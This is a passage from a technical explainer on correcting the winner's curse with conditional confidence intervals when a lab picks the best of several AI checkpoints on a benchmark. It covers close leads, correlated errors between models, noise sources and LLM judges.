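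Their main real example of a clear winner is JOBSTART, a randomized trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 sites in the United States. At the San Jose site, training raised earnings over the third and fourth years by an estimated \$6,547. The next-best site, in Atlanta, managed \$2,093, so the lead was about three standard errors. The naive interval for San Jose is \$3,615 to \$9,479. The conditional interval is \$3,485 to \$9,478, and the corrected estimate is only \$3 lower than the original. (The original report did not give standard errors, so the economists had to reconstruct them.)

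The US Department of Labor tried to copy the San Jose program at 12 new sites, where the estimated effect was a loss of \$1,135. The winner's curse alone cannot explain this loss. After correcting for selection, Andrews and colleagues forecast that a repeat with the same true effect should have found a gain of between \$2,609 and \$10,449. Something about the program, the participants or the local job market must have changed, and a correction for selection does not account for such changes.

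*Online Appendix for Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) gives an example of a near tie from a fundraising experiment by Karlan and List, in which a political charity wrote to 50,083 past donors. A third got a standard letter, and the rest got one of 36 versions that promised to match their donations on various terms. The best version offered a one-for-one match up to \$100,000 and asked for 25% more than the person's largest past gift. It raised \$1.52 per letter, with a standard error of \$0.35, while the runner-up raised \$1.51.

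| Best letter | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | \$1.52 | \$0.83 to \$2.20 |
| Conditional | −\$7.49 | −\$47.66 to \$1.42 |
| Conditional, cut off at zero | \$0 | \$0 to \$1.42 |

The corrected estimate is negative, which is impossible for donations, and even raising it to zero would leave it below \$0.83, the lower end of the naive interval. Even the upper end of the conditional interval is below the \$1.52 that the letter raised. The correction is this large because the letter led by only one cent, or about 0.03 standard errors. If the letter's true average were \$1.52, only about 2% of its wins over a runner-up at \$1.51 would be by a cent or less, so the interval excludes \$1.52.

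The formula is working correctly when it gives an estimate of −\$7.49. A median-unbiased estimate has to be this low when the lead is this small, because such a narrow win is typical only if the true value is very low. But no fundraiser would believe it, and the estimate of zero is hardly more plausible for a letter that brought in real donations.

Andrews and colleagues tested the method by resampling the donation data 10,000 times, treating the original averages as the true values. Of the 37 letters, 31 won at least once. The winner's observed average was too high almost every time, with a median error of \$0.61. The corrected estimate was too high 43% of the time, with a median error of -\$0.18. It should have been too high half the time, but the normal approximation is poor here because only about 20 of the roughly 930 people who received each matching-offer letter donated.

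For the 12 letters that won most often, the conditional interval contained the true value in 96% to 99% of each letter's wins, while the naive interval's coverage was as low as 65% for one of them. However, the corrected estimate was no closer to the truth than the uncorrected average, with a median absolute error of \$0.65 compared with \$0.61.

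## How wide is the interval when the leading scores are close?

The conditional interval widens sharply once the lead falls below about one standard error. For independent scores, its length depends only on the lead, with both measured in standard errors. This table gives both ends of the 95% interval and the median-unbiased estimate, in standard errors from the winner's observed score. The naive interval always runs from −1.96 to +1.96.

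| Lead (standard errors) | Lower end | Median-unbiased estimate | Upper end | Length relative to naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −123 | −23.1 | −0.09 | 31 |
| 0.1 | −36.9 | −6.8 | +1.05 | 9.7 |
| 0.35 | −10.6 | −1.7 | +1.70 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | −7.5 | −1.1 | +1.81 | 2.4 |
| 1 | −3.93 | −0.31 | +1.93 | 1.5 |
| 2 | −2.37 | −0.03 | +1.96 | 1.1 |
| 4 | −1.97 | 0.00 | +1.96 | 1.0 |

In the running example, one standard error is 1.7 points, or 8.5 questions. The winning checkpoint would have to lead by about 17 questions for the correction to be minor, and it leads by three. Leads this small are common. The typical new record on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 beat the old one by 0.8 points, which is about 0.4 standard errors. (Systems that answer the same questions share some of their errors, which lengthens the effective lead.)

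Real data from another field follow the same curve. Hoshino and Nakano (2026), in *Valid Tests and Confidence Intervals in Difference-in-Difference*, estimate policy effects by comparing the affected places with whichever of several control groups best matched their earlier figures. The cutoff is the estimate at which they would have chosen a different control group. In a study of health centers, the estimate was 5.63 standard errors from the cutoff, and the correction left the interval's length unchanged. In a study of policing in Buenos Aires, the distance was 0.76 standard errors, and the interval became 1.77 times as long. For a minimum-wage increase in Washington State, the distance was 0.40, and the interval became 2.82 times as long.

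### A formula for close leads

The lower end has a simple approximation when the lead is small. Write $\ell=x-r$ for the lead. The lower end is the true score $\mu$ at which the chance of scoring above $x$ is only $\alpha/2$ times the chance of scoring above $r$, where $\alpha$ is 0.05 for a 95% interval. Far out in the tail, the area above $z$ is close to $\varphi(z)/z$. When $\mu$ is far below both scores, the two divisors nearly cancel, and the ratio of the two chances is approximately

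$$\exp\left(-\frac{(x-\mu)^2-(r-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{\ell\,[\,2(x-\mu)-\ell\,]}{2\sigma^2}\right)\approx\exp\left(-\frac{\ell\,(x-\mu)}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

Setting this equal to $\alpha/2$ and solving for $\mu$ gives

$$x-\text{lower end}\approx\frac{\sigma^2\ln(2/\alpha)}{\ell}.$$

For a 95% interval, $\ln(2/\alpha)$ is $\ln 40$, or 3.69. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that the approximation becomes exact as the lead shrinks to zero. It is already good at moderate leads, giving 10.5 instead of 10.6 at 0.35 standard errors and 3.7 instead of 3.9 at 1.

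Because the lead is in the denominator, a difference of one question can change the interval a great deal. In the running example, the lead is three questions and the lower end is 64.4%. With a lead of two, the lower end would be 55.6%. If the runner-up had answered 411 questions correctly and trailed by one, the interval would have run from about 29% to 84.4%, but 29% is not a plausible true score for a checkpoint that answered 412 of 500 questions correctly.

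A longer test doesn't narrow the interval if the lead is still one question. The variance is $p(1-p)/n$ and a lead of $k$ questions is $k/n$, so the number of questions cancels when the variance is divided by the lead, and the lower end lies about $3.69\,p(1-p)/k$ below the score. At 82.4%, that is 53 points for a one-question lead, whether the test has 500 questions or 5,000. A longer test helps only if the winner leads by more questions. If the winner kept its lead of 0.6 points on 2,000 questions, the lower end would rise from 64.4% to 77.8%. But if the top checkpoints are equally good, the lead in points will tend to shrink as the noise does.

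Hoshino and Nakano use the same limit to predict that the corrected interval is about 0.93/d times as long as the naive one, where d is the distance from the estimate to the cutoff in standard errors. Their most extreme case is the effect on employment of cuts to TennCare, Tennessee's public health insurance. The cutoff here was 0.0095 standard errors above the estimate, so the corrected interval stretched upwards. It ran from 8.06 to 698 percentage points, which is 98.7 times as long as the naive interval of 0.39 to 7.38. An employment rate can't change by more than 100 points, so most of the corrected interval is impossible.

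### Why a narrow win says so little

If a candidate's true score $\mu$ is far below the runner-up's observed score $r$, the candidate can win only with an extremely lucky draw, and it will usually win by very little. That far above its mean, the normal curve falls almost exponentially, so the candidate's average lead when it wins is about $\sigma^2/(r-\mu)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard error. A candidate 10 standard errors below $r$ wins by about 0.1 standard errors on average, and one 20 below wins by about 0.05. A tiny lead is therefore evidence of a low true score.

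A small lead gives little idea how low the candidate's true score is, because the lab sees only one lead. A single draw from an exponential distribution has a 2.5% chance of exceeding 3.69 times the average, which is why the formula uses 3.69. An observed lead of 0.1 standard errors is therefore compatible with an average lead of 0.027 standard errors, and so with a true score 37 standard errors below the cutoff.

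Fithian and colleagues describe this problem in terms of *leftover information*, the information about the unknown true value that remains after conditioning on the selection. They measure it with Fisher information, which is a measure of how sharply data can distinguish nearby values of an unknown quantity. In their example, a measurement with a standard error of 1 is kept only if it exceeds 3. A kept measurement exceeds 3 by an average of 0.076 if the true value is −10 and 0.071 if it is −11. Individual excesses vary by about 0.07, so one measurement can hardly tell the two true values apart.

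For a normal score, the leftover share is the variance of the winning scores divided by the variance of all the candidate's scores. It depends on where the true score lies relative to the runner-up's observed score:

| True score relative to the runner-up's observed score (standard errors) | Information left after conditioning |
|---|---|
| 2 above | 89% |
| 1 above | 63% |
| Equal | 36% |
| 1 below | 20% |
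| 3 below | 7% |

The interval is wide when the leading scores are close because the correction discards the information used to pick the winner. Fithian and colleagues show that the information lost, on average, equals the information carried by whatever the method conditions on. If a candidate was certain to win, its victory carries no information about it, so nothing is lost. In a close race, the victory is real evidence about the candidate, and the correction discards that evidence. Neufeld and colleagues point out that the leftover information can be arbitrarily close to zero, and that the analyst doesn't control how much remains. By contrast, an analyst who sets aside half the questions for the final estimate always keeps half the information.

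### When the whole interval lies below the score

When the lead is very small, even the upper end of the interval is below the winner's observed score $x$. If the true score were $x$, the share of wins as narrow as the observed one, or narrower, would be $1-0.5/\Phi(\ell/\sigma)$. The interval excludes $x$ when this share is less than 2.5%, which means a lead below 0.032 standard errors. This happened with the fundraising letter, where the lead was 0.029.

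Dzemski, Okui and Wang (2025), in *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods*, study results that researchers report only if they are statistically significant. They find that when an estimate is less than 0.031 standard errors above the cutoff, both ends of the corrected interval are below the cutoff, and both go to minus infinity as that lead shrinks to zero. With their cutoff of 1.64, a test statistic between 1.64 and about 1.66 is significantly positive by the usual test, but the corrected interval contains only negative values. This follows from the formula alone, so it happens whatever the true effect is and whether or not the data are normal.

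When questions are marked right or wrong, a lead this small is possible only on a long test. At a score of 82.4%, one question changes the score by less than 0.032 standard errors only if the test has more than about 6,700 questions. If scores can take any value, as ratings and averaged marks nearly can, eight equally good and independent candidates would produce such a lead in about 4.5% of evaluations.

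Dzemski and his co-authors advise using the method only when the statistic clears the cutoff by a sufficient margin, but this adds a second selection. Suppose a lab publishes the conditional interval only when the lead exceeds one standard error. If the winner's true score equals the runner-up's observed score, coverage among the published intervals is 92% instead of 95%. If the winner's true score is two standard errors below the runner-up's observed score, coverage is 58%. The lab could restore 95% coverage by raising the truncation point by one standard error, but then leads just over one standard error would produce the same enormous intervals.

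### Infinite on average

Kivaranovic and Leeb proved that the conditional interval has infinite expected length. They mainly study the lasso, but their theorem covers any normal variable with known variance that is cut off on one or both sides. A winning candidate's score is cut off from below, so the theorem applies whatever the candidate's true score is, even when that candidate is far better than the rest.

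As the lead $\ell$ approaches zero, the interval's length grows like $1/\ell$. Leads close to zero are not rare enough to offset this growth, because the density of the winning score is positive right down to the cutoff. The average length is therefore infinite, since it includes the infinite area under the curve $1/\ell$ down to zero.

Kivaranovic and Leeb note that an interval with infinite expected length can be short with high probability, so the theorem does not imply that a typical interval is long. If the winner's true score equals the runner-up's observed score, half of the intervals are shorter than 7.5 standard errors, about twice the naive length, but one in twenty is longer than 59, and one in a hundred is longer than about five times that. If the winner's true score is three standard errors above the runner-up's observed score, only about one win in 1,900 has a lead below 0.1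 standard errors. The expected length is infinite in both cases, so it does not help distinguish useful intervals from useless ones.

The infinite expected length also makes simulated averages hard to interpret. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (2026) plots the mean width of conditional intervals for results reported only when they pass a threshold, which is large when the true effect is small. If the expected width is infinite, the height of such a curve depends partly on how many datasets the simulation drew. Infinite expected length is a feature of the normal model more than of a real test, where accuracy cannot fall below zero and the smallest lead, short of a tie, is one question. Some related methods avoid the problem even within the normal model. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020) showed this for selection with added noise in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence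 intervals*.

### Simulated lengths and errors

Because of this theorem, Andrews and colleagues compared median lengths. They simulated 2, 10 and 50 candidates with independent scores and a standard error of 1. All the candidates except one had the same true score, and they varied the gap between that one and the rest. They compared against a *simultaneous interval*, which is wide enough for all the candidates' intervals to contain their true scores at once, including the winner's.

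Once the exceptional candidate was more than four standard errors better than the rest, the conditional interval had the shorter median length in all three settings. For small gaps it could be much longer. When all the candidates are equal, the lengths can be calculated directly:

| Equal candidates | Median length of conditional interval (standard errors) | Length of simultaneous interval |
|---|---|---|
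| 2 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 5.6 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 6.6 |

The naive interval is 3.9 standard errors long in every row, but its coverage is too low for 10 or 50 candidates. With 50 equal candidates, one conditional interval in twenty is longer than about 160 standard errors, while the simultaneous interval is always 6.6. *Locally Simultaneous Inference* (2022) reports a similar pattern in separate simulations, where conditional intervals varied widely in length in every setting and their median length became large as the true values approached equality.

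In the running example, four standard errors is 6.8 points. A gap that large is more likely between a large model and several small ones than between checkpoints from one training run.

In close races, the corrected estimate had a larger typical error than the uncorrected score, and it did relatively worse as the number of candidates grew. With 50 equal candidates, the winner's score is too high by 1.9 to 2.5 standard errors half the time, so the correction should be about 2.2 standard errors nearly every time. But the correction depends on the winner's lead, which varies much more, and the middle half of the corrections runs from 0.9 to 5.4 standard errors. The corrected estimate is too high as often as it is too low, as expected in theory, but in a close race it can miss by more than the overstatement it was meant to remove.

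## What changes when all candidates answer the same questions?

When candidates answer the same questions, their scores share some random error. An easy set of questions raises every score, and raising every score equally doesn't change which one is highest. Selection therefore biases the winner's score less than it would if the scores were independent, so the independence formula corrects too much. If the eight checkpoints' scores have a correlation of 0.6, the conditional interval in the running example is 74.9% to 85.7%, compared with 64.4% to 85.3% under independence.

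### Where the truncation point moves

If the scores are independent, the truncation point is the runner-up's score of 81.8%, because the runner-up would have scored 81.8% however the winner did. When the candidates answer the same questions, their scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a different draw of questions had lowered the winner's score by 1 point. With a correlation of 0.6 and equal standard errors, the runner-up's score would have dropped by 0.6 points on average, so the lead would have shrunk by only 0.4 points. The winner would have had to drop 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 points to lose its 0.6-point lead, so the truncation point is 80.9%.

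Andrews and colleagues give limits that hold for any pattern of correlations. Let $x$ be the winner's score and $\sigma^2$ its variance, and let $c_j$ be the covariance between the winner's score and the score $x_j$ of candidate $j$. The ratio $c_j/\sigma^2$ is the number of points by which candidate $j$'s score tends to move when the winner's moves by one. Subtracting that movement leaves a remainder,

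$$z_j = x_j-\frac{c_j}{\sigma^2}\,x,$$

which is independent of the winner's score, as in the polyhedral lemma. The analyst holds these remainders fixed and lets the winner's score vary.

If the winner had scored $y$ instead of $x$, candidate $j$ would have scored $z_j+(c_j/\sigma^2)\,y$. The winner still wins as long as $y$ is at least this large for every $j$. Write $\ell_j=x-x_j$ for the winner's lead over candidate $j$. Solving each inequality for $y$ gives a lower and an upper limit:

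$$L=\max_{j:\,c_j<\sigma^2}\left[x-\frac{\sigma^2\,\ell_j}{\sigma^2-c_j}\right],\qquad U=\min_{j:\,c_j>\sigma^2}\left[x+\frac{\sigma^2\,\ell_j}{c_j-\sigma^2}\right].$$

A candidate with $c_j=\sigma^2$ sets no limit, because its score moves one for one with the winner's, so the winner's lead over it never changes. When there is no upper limit, the rest of the method stays the same, except that $L$ replaces the runner-up's score in the formula for $F$.

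If all the scores have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation $\rho$, then $c_j=\rho\sigma^2$ and the lower limit becomes

$$L=x-\frac{\ell}{1-\rho},$$

where $\ell$ is the lead over the runner-up. The distance $\ell/(1-\rho)$ is the *effective lead*, and it replaces the observed lead in every earlier table and formula for the interval.

The expected overstatement shrinks too. With equal correlations, each checkpoint's error is the sum of a part that all eight share and a part of its own. Only the second part affects which checkpoint wins, and its standard deviation is $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For eight equally good checkpoints with a correlation of 0.6, the expected overstatement is 2.4 × √0.4, or about 1.5 points. The naive interval covers the winner's true score about 89% of the time instead of 82%.

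This table shows the running example at several correlations, with the lead fixed at three questions. The *disagreement rate* is the share of questions that exactly one of two checkpoints answers correctly.

| Correlation | Disagreement rate | Truncation point (%) | 95% conditional interval (%) | Corrected estimate (%) | Expected overstatement, eight equal checkpoints (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
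| 0 | 29% | 81.8 | 64.4 to 85.3 | 79.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 81.2 | 73.2 to 85.6 | 81.3 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 12% | 80.9 | 74.9 to 85.7 | 81.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 79.4 | 78.1 to 85.7 | 82.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 3% | 76.4 | 79.0 to 85.7 | 82.4 | 0.8 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the correction drops from 2.9 points to 0.7. This is less than the average overstatement of 1.5 points because the correction depends on this one lead. A lead of three questions is ordinary, since eight equally good checkpoints with this correlation would have an average lead of 0.6 points.

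When scores are positively correlated, an analyst who wrongly assumes independence gets a wider interval, and both its ends and the estimate are too low. The estimate falls below the true score in more than half of a candidate's wins, and the true score lies above the upper end in more than 2.5% of them.

### Counting the disagreements

For a small lead, the lower end of the interval depends almost entirely on how often the top two candidates disagree. The earlier approximation put the lower end $\sigma^2\ln(40)/\ell$ below the winner's score. Replacing the lead with the effective lead gives

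$$x-\text{lower end}\approx\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)\ln 40}{\ell}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x-x_j)}{2}\cdot\frac{\ln 40}{\ell},$$

where $j$ is now the runner-up. The second form holds because two scores with equal variances have a difference with variance $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$.

When answers are right or wrong, the difference between two candidates on one question is 1, 0 or −1. Its variance is the disagreement rate minus the square of the lead, as Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, shows. In a close race the squared lead is negligible. Counting everything in questions, the result is

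$$\text{distance to the lower end}\approx 1.84\times\frac{\text{number of disagreements}}{\text{lead}}.$$

Suppose the winning checkpoint correctly answers 31 questions that the runner-up misses, and the runner-up correctly answers 28 that the winner misses. They then disagree on 59 questions, or 11.8% of the test, and the correlation between their results is 0.60. The formula gives a lower end of 75%, about 36 questions below the winner's 412. If they disagreed on the same number of questions but the winner led by only one, the lower end would be about 61%, compared with 29% under independence.

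This formula doesn't depend on accuracy or test length. If two checkpoints disagree on 59 questions and their scores differ by three, the distance to the lower end of the confidence interval is the same number of questions on a test of 500 as on a test of 5,000. The lead needed to make the correction minor also falls, from 17 questions under independence to about seven.

### When the correlations differ

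Real candidates' scores are rarely all equally correlated. Two neighbouring checkpoints may give nearly the same answers, while a checkpoint from much earlier in training may answer quite differently. When the correlations are unequal, the candidate that sets the truncation point may not be the runner-up.

Suppose the runner-up, at 81.8%, has a correlation of 0.9 with the winner. Its limit is 0.6/0.1 = 6 points below the winner's score, at 76.4%. A third checkpoint scored 81.0% and has a correlation of 0.3 with the winner. Its limit is 1.4/0.7 = 2 points below the winner's score, at 80.4%, so it sets the truncation point. It trails by more, but its score would have fallen less than the runner-up's if the winner's had fallen. Readers couldn't tell this from a report that gives only the runner-up's score and its correlation with the winner.

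An upper limit on the winner's score appears when a rival's score tends to move by more than the winner's. This requires the rival's score to be noisier than the winner's and highly correlated with it. For example, if the rival's standard error is twice the winner's and the correlation is 0.8, each extra point for the winner comes with 1.6 points for the rival, so a lead of 0.6 points would disappear if the winner scored 1 point higher. This can happen with graded marks, or when candidates have answered different numbers of questions.

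When all candidates answer the same right-or-wrong questions, and the analyst estimates the variances and covariances from those answers, the variance $\sigma^2$ of the winner's score cannot be smaller than its covariance $c_j$ with candidate $j$'s score. Per question, $\sigma^2-c_j$ equals the share of questions that the winner answers correctly and candidate $j$ does not, minus the winner's accuracy times its lead over candidate $j$. That share is at least as large as the lead, and the accuracy is at most 1, so the difference is never negative.

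### Gains over a baseline

Developers often report a gain over a baseline, such as the model that training started from. Suppose the starting model answered 400 of the same 500 questions correctly (80.0%), so the lab reports a gain of 2.4 points. Subtracting the baseline's score from every candidate's score doesn't change the ranking, so the same limits apply with gains in place of scores.

Let the baseline have the same variance as the checkpoints and the same correlation $\rho$ with each of them. The variance of each gain is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. The covariance of two gains is

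$$\rho\sigma^2-\rho\sigma^2-\rho\sigma^2+\sigma^2=\sigma^2(1-\rho),$$

where the final $\sigma^2$ is the baseline's own variance, which enters both gains. The correlation between gains is therefore one half, whatever the correlation between scores. Dividing the lead by $1-1/2$ puts the truncation point at twice the lead below the reported gain.

In the example, this is 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2 points. With $\rho=0.6$, the standard error of the gain is 1.52 points, and the naive interval runs from −0.6 to 5.4 points. The conditional interval runs from −5.0 to 5.3, with a corrected estimate of 1.6. Its lower end is 7.4 points below the reported gain, almost the same as the 7.5 points for the score itself. When the top scores are close, this distance depends on the difference between the winner and its nearest rival, and subtracting a common baseline doesn't change that difference.

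We can check the figure of one half against results from Hu and Tang, who measured each rewritten prompt's gain over the current prompt on the same questions. The variance between two rewrites implies that the errors in their gains had correlations of about 0.40 to 0.56. The truncation point would lie below the reported gain by 1.7 to 2.3 times the lead.

If the baseline score comes from a different set of questions, its error is independent of the checkpoints' errors. The gains then have a correlation of $(1+\rho)/2$, or 0.8 in the example, and the truncation point is below the reported gain by five times the lead. But the standard error of the gain rises from 1.5 to 2.4 points.

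So far, we have assumed that the lab would release one of the eight checkpoints even if none of them beat the starting model. Many labs would keep the starting model in that case, so the selection event also requires the winner's gain to be positive. Andrews and colleagues derive the truncation point for a winner that must beat a benchmark by some margin. With a margin of zero, the truncation point for the gain is the larger of zero and the limit set by the other checkpoints. If the lab releases a checkpoint only when it gains at least 1 point, 1 replaces zero.

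With equal correlations, the cutoff at zero matters when the gain is less than twice the lead. The gain of 2.4 points is well above twice the lead. If the starting model had scored 82.0%, the gain would be 0.4 points, and zero would be the binding cutoff. The conditional interval for the gain would run from −21.1 to 2.8 points, because the winner would have barely qualified for release.

### How often do AI systems err together?

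The correlation in these formulas is the ordinary correlation between two candidates' marks across questions. It includes the effect of some questions being harder than others, which belongs here because a harder draw of questions would lower both scores. Studies of shared errors often remove that effect to find out whether models are similar in ways that question difficulty doesn't explain.

Wang made the broadest measurements, comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models across many evaluations. The variance of the difference between two models' scores was usually close to the variance of one model's score. If the two scores were independent and equally variable, the difference would have twice that variance, so this implies a correlation of about one half. Wang explains it with a statistical model in which each question has its own success probability, usually near 0 or 1, and both AI models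 share that probability but answer independently. This gives a correlation of exactly one half.

For the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, a correlation of one half would have raised the effective lead of the typical new record in 2025 from 0.4 standard errors to about 0.9. The lower end of the interval would still be nearly 8 points below the record score.

Checkpoints of one model match the running example more closely. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) compares thirteen fine-tuned models with the models they started from. For each pair, it reports both scores and the share of questions that only the starting model answered correctly, which together determine the correlation. Fine-tuning raised Still-1.5B's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 from 82.0% to 83.8%, although 5.0% of the problems went from right to wrong. Another 6.8% must have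 gone from wrong to right, so the disagreement rate is 11.8% and the correlation is 0.59, almost exactly as in the running example.

Across all thirteen pairs, the correlations range from 0.39 to 0.59 on MATH-500, but only from 0.09 to 0.43 on GPQA-Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science test. Guessing probably explains much of the difference. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) gives a formula for the share of answers that would flip between right and wrong through lucky guessing alone. For Still-1.5B on GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question, the formula predicts 28% disagreement, and the actual rate is 34%. Wang found that models scoring close to chance on guessable tests behave more like independent ones. The independence formula is therefore least misleading on tests where the candidates do badly.

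A fine-tuned model and its starting point may differ more than two neighbouring checkpoints do. Li and colleagues also saved eight checkpoints from each of several training runs. In one run, the final checkpoint solved 73.8% of the MATH-500 problems, and 89.6% were solved by at least one of the eight. Eight checkpoints with the final one's accuracy and independent errors would have left almost no problem unsolved, but these eight all failed on the same 10.4%. The checkpoints therefore share many errors, although this figure doesn't give the correlation between each pair.

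Some disagreements between candidates are due only to chance, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang examined two training runs from the same checkpoint on SWE-bench Verified. Varying answers contributed a standard error to the difference between their scores about six times as large as the choice of questions did. At that ratio, averaging five answers per question would cut the variance of the difference by a factor of about 4.5. For a lead of the same size, the lower end of the interval would then be about 4.5 times closer to the winner's score.

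Correlations between models from different developers can vary widely. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.90 within one cluster of models and only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, measured on graded scores for 62 questions. With so few questions, the second figure is uncertain (95% interval roughly −0.13 to 0.36), but its difference from 0.90 is too large to be chance. A rival's effective gap to the winner is ten times its observed gap when their correlation is 0.90, but only 1.1 times when it is 0.12.

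A slightly different measure of shared errors is how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this using multiple-choice answers from 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. The rate was 42% on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second, compared with the 13% and 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after accounting for shared developers and architectures.

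These rates can't go into the truncation formula, because two different wrong answers lower the scores as much as two identical ones. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, use two separate measures. *Joint failure* is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. *Error agreement* is the chance that they give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. Only joint failure affects the scores. In the running example with 59 disagreements, both checkpoints miss 60 questions and at least one misses 119, so joint failure is 50%. If their errors were independent, it would be about 10%.

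Tieman and Markou also tried to predict shared wrong answers among 38 models from their replies to unrelated prompts. They measured how much structure two models' replies had in common by how well a compression program could shrink them together. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of benchmarks. But the association was modest, and the outcome combined how often both models failed a question with how often their wrong answers agreed. Measuring similarity in general writing can't replace comparing the candidates' marks on the test itself.

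### The question-by-candidate table

An analyst therefore needs a table with one row per question and one column per candidate, including every rejected candidate. For right-or-wrong answers, the limit set by each rival takes one extra count. Let $p$ be the winner's accuracy and $a_j$ the share of questions that the winner answers correctly and candidate $j$ does not. The limit is

$$x-\frac{p(1-p)\,\ell_j}{a_j-p\,\ell_j}.$$

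In the example, $a_j$ is 31/500 for the runner-up, and the limit is 1.5 points below the winner's score. The analyst repeats this for the other six rivals and takes the highest limit. For graded marks, the analyst computes the covariances directly from the columns of the table. Like the variances, they are estimates and have errors.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same question-by-question data for comparing two models, but warns that comparing many is hard because the number of pairs grows quickly. The conditional interval avoids most of this problem because it uses only the pairs that include the winner, which for eight checkpoints means seven of the 28 pairs.

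Some public leaderboards already release such tables. Xu and colleagues used the one for SWE-bench Verified, and Wang urges other leaderboards to publish theirs, ideally with several answers per question.

Overall scores alone leave a wide range of possible intervals. With 412 and 409 right answers out of 500, the top two checkpoints could differ on as few as three questions or as many as 179. If the runner-up sets the truncation point, the lower end of the conditional interval could be anywhere from about 60% to 79%. Assuming a correlation of one half gives 73%, which is a reasonable estimate for a test without much guessing, but confirming it requires the table.

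## What if the variance is estimated and the scores are counts?

The conditional interval needs a standard error, and the running example has used $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or 1.7 points. That figure suits a claim about new questions when the 500 questions are independent draws. Other claims need a different standard error, and it usually has to be larger when questions share a source. When the lead is small, the interval is very sensitive to this choice.

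### Which noise to count

Suppose the lab claims only that its fifth checkpoint answered more of these 500 questions correctly than the other seven did. If each checkpoint always gives the same answer to the same question, this is simply a fact about the 500 questions. The fifth checkpoint really is the best on that set, even if it leads by one question, and there is nothing to correct. The overstatement appears only when someone takes 82.4% as a forecast for other questions. Broader claims have to allow for more noise:

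| Claim about the winner | Noise to count | Data needed to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| It got 412 of these 500 right in this run | None | The scores |
| It would average about 82% over many runs on these 500 | Sampled answers | Several answers per question |
| It would score about 82% on new questions | Questions and sampled answers | One answer per question |
| Its training method produces models this good | Also training seeds | Several training runs |
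| Other judges would score it this highly | Also judges | Several judges |

Because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, it has some chance $q$ of answering a given question correctly. Wang calls the resulting variation *prediction noise* and the variation from the choice of questions *data noise*. Their variances add up:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{n}\Big(\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(q)}_{\text{data}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[q(1-q)]}_{\text{prediction}}\Big).$$

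With one answer per question, the sum in brackets is $p(1-p)$, so the usual formula already includes both parts. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the prediction part. In an example by Miller, where $q$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds.

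Wang's statistical model, which gives two AI models' scores a correlation of one half, splits the variance equally between data and prediction noise. The standard error for the same 500 questions is then 1.2 points, and the checkpoints' errors are independent because each samples its own answers. The conditional interval is about 73% to 84.6%, compared with 73.2% to 85.6% for new questions with the matching correlation of one half. The lower ends are nearly the same because the shared difficulty of the questions cancels out of the lead.

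Miller advises against trying to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. In a true-or-false example, a temperature of zero leaves the total variance at 1/4 but turns all of it into data noise, which extra answers cannot reduce. Wang similarly found that on CRUXEval, a coding test, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, but the total hardly changed. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, cites evidence that outputs and automated verdicts can still vary between runs under settings meant to be deterministic.

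Rerunning the whole test measures only prediction noise, since the questions stay the same. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test with fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for basing its confidence intervals on such reruns. A few total scores also give a poor estimate of prediction noise. Wang simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with a 50% chance of a right answer. Estimating the variance from the five totals typically gives an error of about 70%. Estimating it from the five answers to each question, then averaging over questions, reduces the error to about 3%.

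A claim about a training method also has to account for random variation between training runs. Wang compared models that differed only in their random seed. On NQ, a question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, so some seeds did give better models. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, fewer pairs differed significantly. A lab that keeps the best of eight seeds may therefore get a checkpoint that is really better, but it should not expect the same improvement from the next run.

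### When another AI marks the answers

Many tests use a language model as the judge. If the judge is strict with every candidate, all the scores fall together, as they do when the questions are hard, and the winner doesn't change. But a bias toward one candidate's style can change the winner, and asking more questions doesn't remove that bias.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect with 350,000 judgments on a 0-to-5 scale. With a single judge and unlimited questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference between two systems would still be 0.40 to 1.09 points, depending on the question set. The nine judges included a deliberately weak one, and the problem was milder when only six current models were used as judges. Asking the judge which of two answers was better almost eliminated the problem, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer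 came first.

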